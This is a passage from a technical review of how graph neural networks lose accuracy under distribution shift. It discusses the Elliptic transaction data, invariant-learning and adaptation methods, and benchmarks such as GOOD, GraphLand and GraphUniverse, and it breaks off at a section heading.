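| Logistic regression | No | 0.481 | 0.53 |
| MLP | No | 0.653 | 0.549 |
| GCN | Yes | 0.628 | 0.503 |
| GraphSAGE | Yes | Not tested | 0.689 |
| Random forest | No | 0.788 | 0.821 |

The random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, won both times. Maganti presents this as overturning a consensus in favour of GNNs and gives the 2019 forest's score as 0.64, but that forest had already beaten the GCN in the original paper. The forest's lead is probably real, because Maganti used the neural networks' test scores to decide when to stop training them, which can only inflate those scores.

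In snapshot 43, a dark market, an online market for illegal goods, suddenly closed. Every method in the 2019 paper did badly from then on, including the forest. The scores in the table hide this because they pool all 15 test snapshots. Maganti's results for one version of GraphSAGE show what happened:

| Snapshot | Illicit share of labelled transactions | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 13.6% | 83% | 0.784 |
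| 42 | 11.1% | 36% | 0.346 |
| 43 | 1.8% | 6% | 0.016 |
| 46 | 0.3% | 1% | 0.012 |
| 49 | 11.8% | 4% | 0.027 |

The model was already getting worse before the closure, with F1 more than halving from snapshot 35 to snapshot 42. The illicit share varied between 1.9% and 14.7% over that period but was similar at the start and end. After the closure, the model failed almost completely.

The fall in the illicit share can explain only part of the collapse. Maganti attributes the collapse to this fall, which leaves the model with the wrong threshold for flagging a transaction. But suppose a detector catches 70% of illicit transactions and wrongly flags 1% of licit ones. If the illicit share falls from 11.1% to 1.8% and nothing else changes, its F1 falls from 0.79 to 0.62, not to 0.02. By snapshot 49 the illicit share was back at its training level, and the model still missed 96% of illicit transactions.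 Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks transactions without any threshold, fell from 0.483 before the closure to 0.031 after it, about the same as a random ranking would score.

More likely, the illicit transactions changed. Those connected with the market disappeared, and the ones that remained or came later looked different, which is concept shift. Maganti found that features across all transactions had hardly changed, but illicit transactions are so rare that they could change completely without affecting that measure much.

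The closure broke models with and without edges, so the failure isn't specific to message passing. Maganti argues that the edges made matters worse, but one experiment used a weak version of GraphSAGE, which scored 0.290 with the real edges, 0.316 with none and 0.380 with random ones. The version that scored 0.689 had trained only on the first 34 snapshots, and it beat the MLP by 14 points. When the test snapshots were present during training, the same model scored 0.294. Maganti blames edges between training and test transactions, but there are none. The cause may be batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using averages over all the nodes, including those from the test period. Information about neighbours also helped the forest, whose F1 in the 2019 paper rose from 0.694 to 0.788 when it could use the 72 neighbour summaries.

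Elliptic has since become a standard test of whether models stay accurate as data changes over time. *Complementary Supervised and Self-Supervised Representations for Out-of-Distribution Graph Learning* (2026) trains on snapshots 7 to 11, validates on the next five and tests on the remaining 33 in nine groups. Researchers often leave out the first six snapshots because, according to *Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2025), each has fewer than ten illicit transactions among thousands of nodes. Wu and colleagues used a similar split in 2022. Their method for handling shift also lost accuracy after the closure, though less than ordinary training did.

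Retraining on new labels didn't solve the problem either. Weber and colleagues retrained their random forest after every test snapshot, as if investigators had immediately labeled every transaction correctly, but it still couldn't reliably find the new illicit ones. The weeks after the closure had too few illicit transactions for it to learn much.

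## How do training and adaptation methods try to cope with shift?

No method can prepare a model for every possible shift, so each assumes that something stays the same between the old and new data. The data developers have partly determines what they can assume. Zhang and colleagues distinguish generalisation, where no data from the new source is available, from adaptation, where some is, often without labels. Adaptation can happen during training, using both the old and new graphs, or at the time of use, using only the trained model and the new graph.

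### Learning what holds in every environment

Invariant learning assumes that some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, and tries to find them by comparing environments.

Suppose two laboratories supply training graphs, each made of a small motif attached to a larger base graph. A house-shaped motif indicates one class and a cycle the other, and the motif matches the label in 80% of graphs from each laboratory. The base merely correlates with the class. It matches the label in 95% of graphs from the first laboratory and 85% from the second, but only 20% from a third laboratory that supplied no training data.

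| Model predicts from | Error, laboratory 1 | Error, laboratory 2 | Average | Worst | Error, new laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 80% |
| Motif | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the base because it minimises the average error. Group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst group's loss, $\max_e R_e(\theta)$, where each group is an environment $e$ with average loss $R_e(\theta)$, but it also chooses the base. This method helps when new data contain the same groups in different proportions, because the loss on any mixture of groups is at most the loss on the worst one. That bound doesn't cover the third laboratory, which isn't a mixture of the first two.

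Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, instead look for a representation $\Phi$ on which a single classifier $w$ is the best possible in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_e(w \circ \Phi) \le R_e(v \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every environment } e \text{ and every other classifier } v$$

In the example, the best classifier using the base is 95% confident in the first laboratory and 85% confident in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. For the motif, the right confidence is 80% in both, so the constraint holds.

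This problem is hard to solve directly, so invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses a penalty in practice:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the prediction itself and $w$ is a number that multiplies it. If a multiplier slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in some environment, the gradient isn't zero and the training objective adds a penalty. A model that used the base with a compromise confidence of 90% would be underconfident in the first laboratory and overconfident in the second, so it would incur a penalty in both.

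Risk extrapolation, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), penalises differences in loss between environments:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_e R_e(\theta) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1, \dots, R_m\big)$$

With error rates as the loss, the risk extrapolation objective is $0.20 + 0.0025\beta$ for a classifier that uses the base and 0.40 for one that uses the motif, so the motif has the lower value only if $\beta$ is above 80. Choosing $\beta$ by accuracy on more graphs from the same two laboratories would favour the base. Risk extrapolation also doesn't distinguish a poor fit from noisy data. If one laboratory's measurements are noisier, equalising the losses can require worse predictions for the other laboratory. IRM handles this case better.

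Both methods may need more environments than most graph datasets have. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) assumed unlimited data and analysed a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others change with the environment. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor only if there are more environments than changing features. With too few environments, a predictor that uses only the changing features can have a lower loss than the right one. In the non-linear case, a predictor can look almost perfectly invariant during training but act like an ERM model once the environment differs enough. These results also apply to penalties on the variance of the losses.

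### Graph versions: EERM, DIR and CIGA

In node-level tasks there is often only one training graph, and so only one environment. EERM, which Wu and colleagues proposed alongside their linear example of a misleading feature, creates artificial environments by editing the graph. Several generators add and delete edges, and the GNN trains on the results:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathrm{Var}(L_1, \dots, L_K) + \frac{\beta}{K} \sum_{k=1}^K L_k$$

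$L_k$ is the loss on the graph from generator $k$. The generators train against the GNN, editing the graph to maximize the variance of these losses. The edits are discrete, so the generators use reinforcement learning.

The linear example shows why equal losses are a useful target. The GNN's loss depends on the misleading feature's offset in each environment unless the GNN gives that feature zero weight. But editing edges can't create a new offset, because averaging preserves a constant added to every node's feature. EERM also assumes that the edits don't change the correct labels.

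For whole graphs, the usual approach is to extract the part that determines the label. DIR, from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, does so in four steps:

1. A GNN scores every edge and keeps the highest-scoring share, such as 40%. These edges form the rationale.
2. DIR stores the remainder of each graph.
3. It pairs each rationale with remainders from other graphs, keeping the rationale's label.
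4. It trains the model to have a low average loss and a low variance of loss across the different remainders.

At inference, the model predicts from the rationale alone. To test this, Wu and colleagues built Spurious-Motif, a synthetic dataset of 18,000 graphs in which the motif alone determines the label. In one version, 90% of the training graphs with a house motif have a tree base, while the test graphs combine motifs and bases at random. If DIR correctly extracts the house, swapping the tree for a ladder or wheel teaches the model to ignore the base.

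If it extracts the tree instead, the swaps have the opposite effect and reinforce the mistake. In the two-laboratory example, exchanging motifs between graphs would reduce the motif's agreement with the label from 80% to 50%, while the base would still agree with the label in 90% of the pooled graphs.

CIGA avoids swapping. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, look for the part that graphs of the same class have most in common:

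$$\max \; I(\hat G_c; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat G_c \in \arg\max_{|\hat G_c| \le s} I(\hat G_c;\, \tilde G_c \mid Y)$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. $\hat G_c$ is the extracted part of a graph, $\tilde G_c$ is the part extracted from another graph with the same label, and $s$ is a size limit. Without the limit, the whole graph would be a solution. The right size is rarely known, so a second version drops the limit and trains the model so that the rest of the graph also predicts the label, but no better than the extracted part does. This discourages the model from including pieces of the base in the extracted part.

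CIGA assumes that the motif is tied to the class at least as closely as the base is. This assumption fails in the two-laboratory example, where the base matches the label more often than the motif does, so CIGA would tend to extract the base.

### When the data can't identify the right part

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, give a case that no algorithm can solve without knowing which graph came from which environment. The motif disagrees with the label in 20% of graphs in both environments, while the base disagrees in 10% in one and 30% in the other. Comparing the environments shows that the motif is the stable part. But if the environments are equally large and their graphs are pooled, both parts disagree with the label in 20% of graphs. Swapping the roles of motif and base would produce exactly the same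 pooled data, so an algorithm that correctly chose the motif in the original case would wrongly choose it in the swapped one.

They derive two necessary conditions. The base's relation to the label must differ between training environments, and the same part must have the stronger link to the label throughout. (Their formula for the second condition requires only that the two links differ in strength within each environment. The example satisfies that, so the stricter wording is needed to exclude it.)

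Even the stricter conditions aren't sufficient without environment labels. Suppose that in the pooled data one part disagrees with the label in 20% of graphs and the other in 30%. The first rate could be stable across environments while the second varies between 25% and 35%, or the second could be stable while the first varies between 15% and 25%. Both cases meet the conditions and give identical pooled data. Telling them apart requires other information, such as a record of where each graph came from or a chemist's knowledge of which group matters.

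The same paper's method, GALA, first trains an ordinary model and separates the graphs that model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. It then extracts what graphs of the same class share across the two groups. On synthetic graphs where the motif agreed with the label 70% of the time and the base 90%, GALA scored 72.5%, compared with 43.6% for CIGA and 42.7% for ERM. By the argument above, this success must depend on more than how often each part agrees with the label. It may also depend on GNNs learning some shapes more easily than others.

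Newer methods still try to work without environment labels. Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025) assume in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* that the part of a graph that determines its label varies less between environments than the rest. They estimate variation from the length of the vector that represents a graph, which shrank on shifted test data and shrank further as they rewired more edges at random. Their method, IDG, therefore extracts the part with the longest vector, which should help exclude unfamiliar bases. But a tree that accompanies most houses in the training data is also familiar, so it is not clear that IDG would exclude it.

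*Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* keeps every node and generates new features and fractional edge weights, rather than extracting some nodes and deleting the rest. A single atom can carry both relevant and misleading information, so keeping or deleting it whole is always partly wrong. The method separates the two more flexibly, but it doesn't identify which information is stable.

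### Aligning, mixing and generating examples

Alignment uses unlabelled graphs from the new source during training. The model learns to classify the old data while making the two sets of representations look alike:

$$\min \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} + \lambda\, d\big(P_{\text{old}}(H),\, P_{\text{new}}(H)\big)$$

$H$ stands for the representations and $d$ for a distance between their distributions. A common choice for $d$ is how well a second network can tell old representations from new ones. Removing the difference between the distributions helps if it is superficial, such as a change of measuring scale.

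Alignment goes wrong when class proportions change, as both *Invariant Risk Minimization* and the risk extrapolation paper point out. Suppose 12% of old transactions are illicit but only 2% of new ones are. If a model's representations are perfectly aligned and it flags 12% of the old transactions, it also flags 12% of the new ones, so at least 10% of all new transactions are false alarms.

Graph domain adaptation also typically assumes that the rule linking graphs to labels stays the same, according to Zhang and colleagues. The two-class CSBM shows what can happen when that rule changes. If homophily falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the two classes swap neighbourhood averages, but the combined distribution of these averages stays the same. Alignment therefore has no difference to correct, even though accuracy in the earlier ten-neighbour example falls from 93% to 7%.

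Mixing creates training examples between existing ones. For two examples with representations $H_i$ and $H_j$ and labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, the new example is

$$\tilde H = \lambda H_i + (1-\lambda) H_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Mixing representations avoids the problem that the nodes of two graphs rarely correspond. It discourages abrupt changes in prediction, on the assumption that labels change gradually too. Random mixing doesn't break a misleading correlation, because a blend of a house on a tree and a cycle on a ladder still links the tree to the house. Mixing graphs with the same label but different bases can break it, but requires someone to know which bases differ.

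Sharpness-aware training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after a small change to them. Qiu, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, apply the idea to graph representations. They estimate how far an example can move before its predicted class changes:

$$r(x) \approx \frac{g(x)}{\lVert \nabla g(x) \rVert_2}$$

where $g(x)$ is the correct class's lead over the next best. If training doubles the lead from 2 to 4 but raises the gradient from 4 to 16, this radius falls from 0.5 to 0.25. In their experiments the radius kept shrinking during training, while test accuracy rose and then declined.

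E2A moves representations away from the training data, in the direction that lowers the model's class scores overall, and fine-tunes the model on the shifted representations. The E2A paper includes a proof that lower scores go with a smaller radius. This can't hold for every classifier, because adding the same number to all of an example's class scores changes their level but not the prediction. The method is also aimed at examples close to the training data, so it offers little protection if what neighbours mean is reversed.

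### Adapting at the time of use

A deployed model has no labels for the new graph, so any adjustment has to use a substitute goal that doesn't require them. GTrans (Jin et al., 2022) changes the test graph's features and edges while keeping the model fixed. It searches for changes that keep each node's representation stable when some edges are dropped, but distinct from representations computed with shuffled features.

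Other methods update the model, often to make its predictions more confident. This helps if most of the predictions are already right. But in the homophily example, a model trained at homophily 0.8 is wrong about two times in three at 0.4, so raising its confidence would reinforce those errors.

A second prediction task with easily computed labels is a safer guide, but only if the model's errors on it resemble its errors on the main task. Suppose a molecule's true energy is 10 and the model predicts 12. A formula that is quick to compute gives 9, and the model predicts that the formula will give 11. Both predictions are too high, so a training step that lowers the second will probably lower the first. If the formula gave 13, a step that corrected the second prediction would raise both and make the energy prediction worse.

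### Interatomic potentials

*Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields* (Kreiman and Krishnapriyan, 2025) tested both kinds of adaptation on interatomic potentials. These models, mostly GNNs, predict a structure's energy and the force on each atom, replacing slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Atoms are nodes, and an edge joins any two within a cutoff distance of each other.

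Four of the largest open models, two of them trained on over 100 million structures, had force errors 2 to 10 times larger under shift, so size alone didn't protect them. The shifts included structures with unfamiliar sizes, connections and force strengths. Errors grew even when forces were weaker than in training.

The first remedy changes the test graph. Radius refinement tries ten cutoff distances and picks the one that makes the graph most like the training graphs, judged by the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, $I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$. These eigenvalues summarise how well connected a graph is. If four atoms sit in a row, each 2 ångströms from the next, a 3-ångström cutoff gives a chain with eigenvalues 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. A 7-ångström cutoff links every pair and gives 0, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33. If the training molecules were densely linked, the method would choose the longer cutoff.

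The second remedy, test-time training, changes the model. The network first learns to predict the output of a fast model, either a physical one or a simple learned one. Its developers then freeze the shared representation and train a separate output layer on quantum-mechanical data. When a new molecule arrives, the fast model labels it, and a few training steps adjust the shared representation to fit those labels.

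The test set contained 10,000 new molecules. Errors are in millielectronvolts per ångström.

| Model | Force error before | Remedy | Force error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-OFF | 26.75 | Radius refinement | 26.0 |
| GemNet-T | 22.9 | Test-time training | 19.9 |

Radius refinement reduced the average error by only 3%, although the error fell much more for some molecules. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan say it almost never does harm, because the original cutoff remains an option. They found this experimentally but can't guarantee it, since the method picks the cutoff by connectivity and can't measure the error. Test-time training reduced the error by 13%, which closed about 30% of the gap to GemNet-T's error of 12.9 on familiar molecules. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan prove only that a step towards one simple physical formula helps on some inputs, not on all.

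The benefit of test-time training was clearer in a harder test, where it let a model trained only on aspirin, benzene and uracil stably simulate toluene and naphthalene. Without it, the model couldn't do so even with time steps 5,000 times shorter.

Test-time training can also reduce the number of new labels needed, each of which requires a computationally intensive quantum-mechanical calculation. An ordinary GemNet-T had to train on half of the available new data to match its accuracy on familiar molecules, but 5% was enough when test-time training came first.

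## How much accuracy is lost under shift, and do special methods recover it?

A GNN can lose almost none of its accuracy under shift or well over half, depending on the data and how researchers construct the shift. The special training methods described in the previous section usually recover little of the loss. Changing the architecture sometimes recovers far more, although the evidence comes mostly from artificial data.

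### GOOD: covariate and concept shift on the same data

Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) built *GOOD*, a benchmark that tests both kinds of shift on the same data. It has 11 datasets, six with labels for whole graphs, such as molecules, and five with labels for nodes. For each dataset, they chose one or two properties that shouldn't determine the label, such as a molecule's size or a paper's year, giving 17 pairs of dataset and property. Each pair has three splits, one with covariate shift, one with concept shift and one with no shift, for a total of 51.

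For covariate shift, the examples were sorted by the chosen property and split so that the training, validation and test sets had different values. In a dataset of handwritten digits converted to graphs, the training digits have five colours, the validation digits a sixth and the test digits a seventh. For concept shift, the relationship between the property and the label was changed. Each of ten colours mostly goes with one digit in the training set but is unrelated to the digit in the test set. The properties of real data, such as molecules, can't be altered in this way, so examples were selected with probabilities that depended on both the property and the label.

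The table compares ERM with the best special method on nine of the splits. Scores are accuracy, except for the HIV molecules, where the score is AUC for predicting whether a molecule stops the virus from replicating.

| Data | What shifts | ERM, familiar data | ERM, shifted data | Best special method, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | Year (covariate) | 72.7% | 71.1% | 71.3% (Mixup) |
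| arXiv papers | Number of links (covariate) | 77.5% | 58.9% | 59.1% (GroupDRO) |
| HIV molecules | Molecular core (covariate) | 82.8% | 69.6% | 70.8% (VREx) |
| HIV molecules | Size (covariate) | 83.7% | 59.9% | 60.1% (Deep Coral) |
| HIV molecules | Size (concept) | 88.1% | 63.3% | 72.6% (DIR) |
| Motifs on base graphs | Base (covariate) | 92.6% | 68.7% | 71.5% (VREx) |
| Coloured digits | Colour (covariate) | 78.0% | 28.6% | 29.1% (DANN) |
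| Coloured digits | Colour (concept) | 90.0% | 42.9% | 43.3% (GroupDRO) |
| University web pages | University (covariate) | 38.3% | 14.3% | 24.6% (EERM) |

GroupDRO minimises the worst group's loss, and VREx uses risk extrapolation. DANN and Deep Coral are alignment methods, and Mixup trains on blends of examples.

The arXiv rows use the same citation graph, yet the loss is under two points when the training and test papers differ in year and nearly 19 when they differ in number of links. Accuracy under shift therefore depends on the type of shift as well as the dataset and model. Some of the lost accuracy may also have come from an unreliable shortcut. When colour is unrelated to the digit, the model scores 78.0% on familiar data, so about 12 of the 47 points it loses under concept shift came from using colour to predict the digit.

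In five of the nine rows, the best special method gained about half a point or less, even though choosing it by test score inflates the gain. No method was best everywhere. Of the 34 shifted splits, counting covariate and concept shift separately, GroupDRO led on eight, VREx on seven and Mixup on six. Mixup's six were all node-level tasks.

The two large gains in the table are less impressive in context. DIR beat ERM by nine points under concept shift in molecule size, but trailed it by nearly three under covariate shift in the same property. DIR also trailed ERM, by 72.1% to 81.4%, under concept shift in the base on GOOD's motif data, which is adapted from DIR's own test set, Spurious-Motif. EERM beat ERM on familiar university web pages too, by 47.0% to 38.3%, so much of its lead under shift may come from a better fit to a small dataset. EERM ran out of memory on the arXiv graph.

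How researchers decide when to stop training can matter more than which training method they use. Gui and colleagues saved the model at many points during training and picked one version using a validation set that was itself shifted. For ERM under concept shift in molecule size, this gave 63.3%, compared with 44.8% when they used unshifted validation data. The difference of more than 18 points is twice DIR's gain. Picking a version this way requires labelled data from a shifted source, which a developer may not have.

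They concluded that existing methods can improve generalisation only slightly, and that a method that helps with one type of shift may not help with the other.

Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, argue that GOOD can properly separate the two kinds of shift only in synthetic graphs or by adding artificial features such as colour. They also point out that GOOD's node-level splits rely mainly on features, and that the only structural property used is the number of links. Gui and colleagues partly concede the first point, saying that their concept shifts always bring some covariate shift. It is also debatable whether every property they chose is irrelevant to the label, since a molecule's size, for instance, may well affect what it does.

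### Unpopular, distant and loosely connected nodes

Bazhenov and colleagues' alternative works on any graph. They calculate a structural property for every node, sort the nodes by it, and treat one half as familiar and the other as shifted. They train on 30% of all nodes, drawn at random from the familiar half. The main test uses the 40% of all nodes at the shifted end of the ordering.

They tried three properties. The popularity split trains on nodes with high PageRank, which is the share of time that a random walker spends at each node:

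$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,A D^{-1}\pi + \alpha\, p$$

At each step, the walker follows a random link with probability $1-\alpha$ and otherwise jumps to a node drawn from the distribution $p$, which here is uniform. This imitates a company that labels its most visited pages or most influential users first. For the locality split, every jump returns to the same well-connected node, so the familiar half is the region around that node. A web crawler that started there and followed links would collect the same region.

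The density split uses the fraction of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other:

$$c_i = \frac{2\gamma_i}{d_i(d_i-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours and $\gamma_i$ the number of links between them. A node with four neighbours that have three links among them has $c_i = 0.5$. The model trains on nodes with high values. Each link between two neighbours forms a triangle with the node, and standard GNNs can't count triangles.

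The table shows the relative loss in accuracy on the shifted nodes for a GCN trained with ERM. On the citation graph CoraML, for example, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 72.1% under the locality split, a drop of 12.3 points and a relative loss of 14.6%.

| Graph | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 3.9% | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| CiteSeer | 0.0% | 26.5% | 8.4% |
| Amazon Photos | 8.5% | 30.9% | 3.6% |
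| Co-authors in computer science | 3.1% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Products | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Average of all eight graphs | 4.4% | 13.6% | 5.5% |

The large average loss for locality depends on the size of the training region. When Bazhenov and colleagues treated 70% of the nodes as familiar instead of half, the loss fell to 4.7%, and at 90% it was 1.0%. At 90%, density became the hardest split, with a loss of 10.6%. A developer with labels from only one part of a graph can therefore expect a large loss, but labels from a wider area remove most of it. The locality split also changes the mix of classes more than the other two splits, which probably explains part of the loss.

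Some of the loss may not come from shift. Unpopular nodes have fewer links, so a GNN has less evidence about them and would probably make more mistakes on them even if it had trained on similar nodes.

### Recovering accuracy or noticing the shift

The same study ranked ERM and five other methods on each of seven graphs. On shifted nodes, Mixup had the best average rank under the popularity shift, and an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained GNNs, had the best under the locality and density shifts. EERM, DANN and Deep Coral ranked about the same as ERM. On CoraML's locality split, Mixup scored 78.4%, the ensemble 75.4%, ERM 72.1% and DANN 65.0%.

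Neither winner is designed for a particular shift, and Mixup also had the best average rank on familiar nodes in all three splits. Its gain therefore seems to come from generally better training rather than from handling shift. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Bazhenov and colleagues ran Mixup and the other special methods in GOOD's software but ran ERM and the ensemble in their own.

Bazhenov and colleagues also measured whether the GCN became less certain on shifted nodes. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many classes. The AUROC is the chance that a random shifted node has higher entropy than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. It averaged 81.4% for popularity, 85.7% for locality and 52.1% for density. They attribute the density result to GNNs' inability to count triangles.

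The AUROC varied widely around this average. On CoraML, where density shift reduced accuracy the most, it was 81.6%. On Products it was 36.0%, so the model was usually *more* certain about the shifted nodes, but it lost almost no accuracy there. Low uncertainty is reasonable if the predictions are still right. The worrying case is the graph of computer products on Amazon, where accuracy fell by 7.9% and the AUROC was only 44.2%.

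Improving accuracy under shift can make the shift harder to detect. Bazhenov and colleagues replaced the GCN layers with GraphSAGE layers and let information skip layers. Under popularity shift, the new model was more accurate on five of the seven graphs and tied on the other two, but its entropy was worse at detecting shifted nodes on all seven. If a model represents unfamiliar nodes like familiar ones, it can classify the unfamiliar nodes well but can no longer distinguish them from the familiar ones. The pattern was similar under locality shift, with smaller accuracy gains. The trade-off isn't universal, since under density shift detection improved on four graphs and got worse on three.

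### Industrial data split by time

*GraphLand* (Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) collects 14 node-level datasets from industry, including a web graph of nearly three million sites, road networks, social networks and shopping data. Ten of them record when each node appeared, so models can be trained on the oldest half of the nodes and tested on the newest quarter. For comparison, the paper also uses a random split with the same proportions, which is the usual way to test models. A third setup splits the nodes by time and also removes the later ones from the graph during training, as they would be missing in practice.

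The table gives each model's score on a random split, a split by time, and a split by time with the later nodes hidden. The GNN is a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The other model uses boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. Boosted trees can't take a graph as input, so the researchers gave them the mean, maximum and minimum of each feature among a node's neighbours. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in a numerical label that the model explains.

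| Task (measure) | Same guess for every node, random → time | GAT | Boosted trees with neighbour features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product category (accuracy) | 19.5 → 19.6 | 79.2 → 61.3 → 59.3 | 67.1 → 52.5 → 47.5 |
| User's region (accuracy) | 3.8 → 3.0 | 46.7 → 20.4 → 13.4 | 12.2 → 5.5 → 4.6 |
| Banned workers (average precision) | 21.8 → 8.6 | 63.8 → 38.6 → 24.5 | 62.2 → 31.8 → 45.5 |
| Product price ($R^2$) | 0.0 → −2.9 | 81.7 → 70.8 → 69.7 | 79.8 → 71.4 → 68.9 |
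| Views of a streamer ($R^2$) | 0.0 → −22.3 | 76.1 → 66.3 → 61.4 | 62.1 → 43.6 → 24.8 |
| Clicks on adverts ($R^2$) | 0.0 → 0.0 | 35.7 → 39.2 → 37.2 | 35.4 → 38.7 → 33.0 |

Splitting the data by time lowered the GAT's score on all of the ten datasets except the one on advert clicks. The drops are much larger than the 1.6 points on GOOD's arXiv citation graph, so that graph is a poor guide to how much performance models lose over time on other datasets.

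The second column shows that the labels shifted too. Only 8.6% of the later workers were banned, compared with 21.8% in the random test set, and average precision tends to fall when the class of interest becomes rarer. So part of the drop from 63.8 to 38.6 would happen even if the model recognised banned workers as well as before. The same effect can't explain the fall for users' regions, where the model's score more than halved while the score from the best single guess hardly changed.

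Hiding the later nodes usually lowered scores a little more, and sometimes much more. Scores on the banned-workers data varied by up to ten points between runs, so the apparent gain for the trees may mean little.

In a separate test with random splits and only 10% of the nodes labelled, boosted trees had the best score on four of the 14 datasets, three of which had numerical labels. Similarly, a random forest beat the GNNs on Elliptic. But the boosted trees were far behind at predicting users' regions, where the graph matters most, and couldn't finish training on the web graph within 24 hours.

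Four graph foundation models, which are pre-trained on other graphs, did badly. In predicting product categories with the split by time, all four scored below the 19.6% achieved by always guessing the most common category. In 2025, the same research group introduced two models that do much better on these datasets.

GraphLand measures how much accuracy is lost under shift but includes no methods designed for it. Bazhenov and colleagues recommend retraining often on new data. That is sensible when a network changes gradually, but on Elliptic, even retraining after every snapshot didn't restore a model's performance after the dark market closed.

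### Controlled shifts in synthetic graphs

Real datasets change in several ways at once, so researchers can rarely tell which change reduced accuracy. *GraphUniverse* generates graphs in which they can change one property at a time. It first defines a set of communities, each with its own typical features, number of links and tendency to link to each of the others. Every graph contains a random selection of these communities, and its homophily, average degree and size are drawn from chosen ranges. A community keeps its characteristics from graph to graph, so a model can learn to recognise it in one graph and find it in another.

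The study tuned nine architectures on families of 1,000 graphs. Their ranking depended on whether the test graph was new. GPS, which combines message passing with a transformer's attention to all nodes, was consistently near the top. GIN, a GNN that sums over neighbours instead of averaging, did very well when trained and tested on a single graph but poorly on new graphs. Neural Sheaf Diffusion, which learns a separate transformation for each edge, showed the reverse pattern. A ranking from a transductive benchmark such as Cora may therefore not apply to a model used on new graphs.

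The same shift could also help or harm a model, depending on the homophily of its training graphs. Raising homophily by 0.1 improved some models trained on graphs with medium homophily but lowered the accuracy of GraphSAGE when it was trained on graphs with almost none. This makes sense if a model trained on graphs whose links nearly always join different communities learns to treat a neighbour's community as evidence that a node belongs to a different one.

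Graph size had little effect on how well models identified communities. Models trained on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes lost only about 2% in accuracy on graphs with several hundred more nodes, because this task depends on a node's surroundings. Size mattered more for counting all the triangles in a graph. GIN, GPS and Neural Sheaf Diffusion could all do this on small graphs, but GIN failed on larger ones.

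To check whether the results apply outside the generator, the study made synthetic copies of five real datasets and compared how models ranked on each dataset and its copy. Among models that use the graph, the rankings were positively correlated for all five, while copies from an older generator that makes single graphs gave negative correlations for about half. This supports using the newer generator's graphs to choose between architectures, but it is weaker support for using them to predict how much accuracy a model will lose, because the newer generator assumes Gaussian features and leaves out structures such as extra triangles.

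### Changing the architecture instead of the training

Most tests of special methods use one GNN throughout. *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (Niv and Rabin, 2025) combined three architectures with ERM and six special methods on four of GOOD's covariate shifts. The architectures were GIN with an extra node linked to all the others, a transformer that uses only attention, and GPS. All three had about the same number of trained weights on each task. The table shows accuracy on shifted data.

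| Shift | GIN, ERM | GIN, best special method | Attention only, ERM | GPS, ERM | GPS, best special method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of digits | 28.7% | 29.9% | 23.4% | 87.0% | 89.3% |
| Size of motif graphs | 37.2% | 54.2% | 88.3% | 84.2% | 82.9% |
| Base of motif graphs | 47.2% | 58.7% | 92.5% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Length of sentences | 69.6% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 80.9% | 81.1% |

GPS with ordinary training beat GIN trained with its best special method on all four shifts. On the coloured digits, where GPS scored 89.3% on familiar colours, it recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. The reason is unclear, because neither message passing nor attention alone did nearly as well.

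The size of the transformers' advantage over GIN is less certain than it looks in the table, because GIN scored lower here than in the original benchmark. On the sentences, Gui and colleagues' ERM model scored 77.8% with the same architecture, also using familiar validation data, compared with 69.6% here. GPS leads by three points against the benchmark score, rather than 11. On the motif graphs, the transformers are still far ahead of Gui and colleagues' GIN without the extra node, which scored 70.0% when the base changed and 51.3% when the size changed.

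The three shifts with big gains are all artificial. The gain was small on the sentences, which are the only natural data in the test. All four datasets also consist of small graphs, on which attention between every pair of nodes is computationally feasible.

### Do newer methods beat ordinary training?

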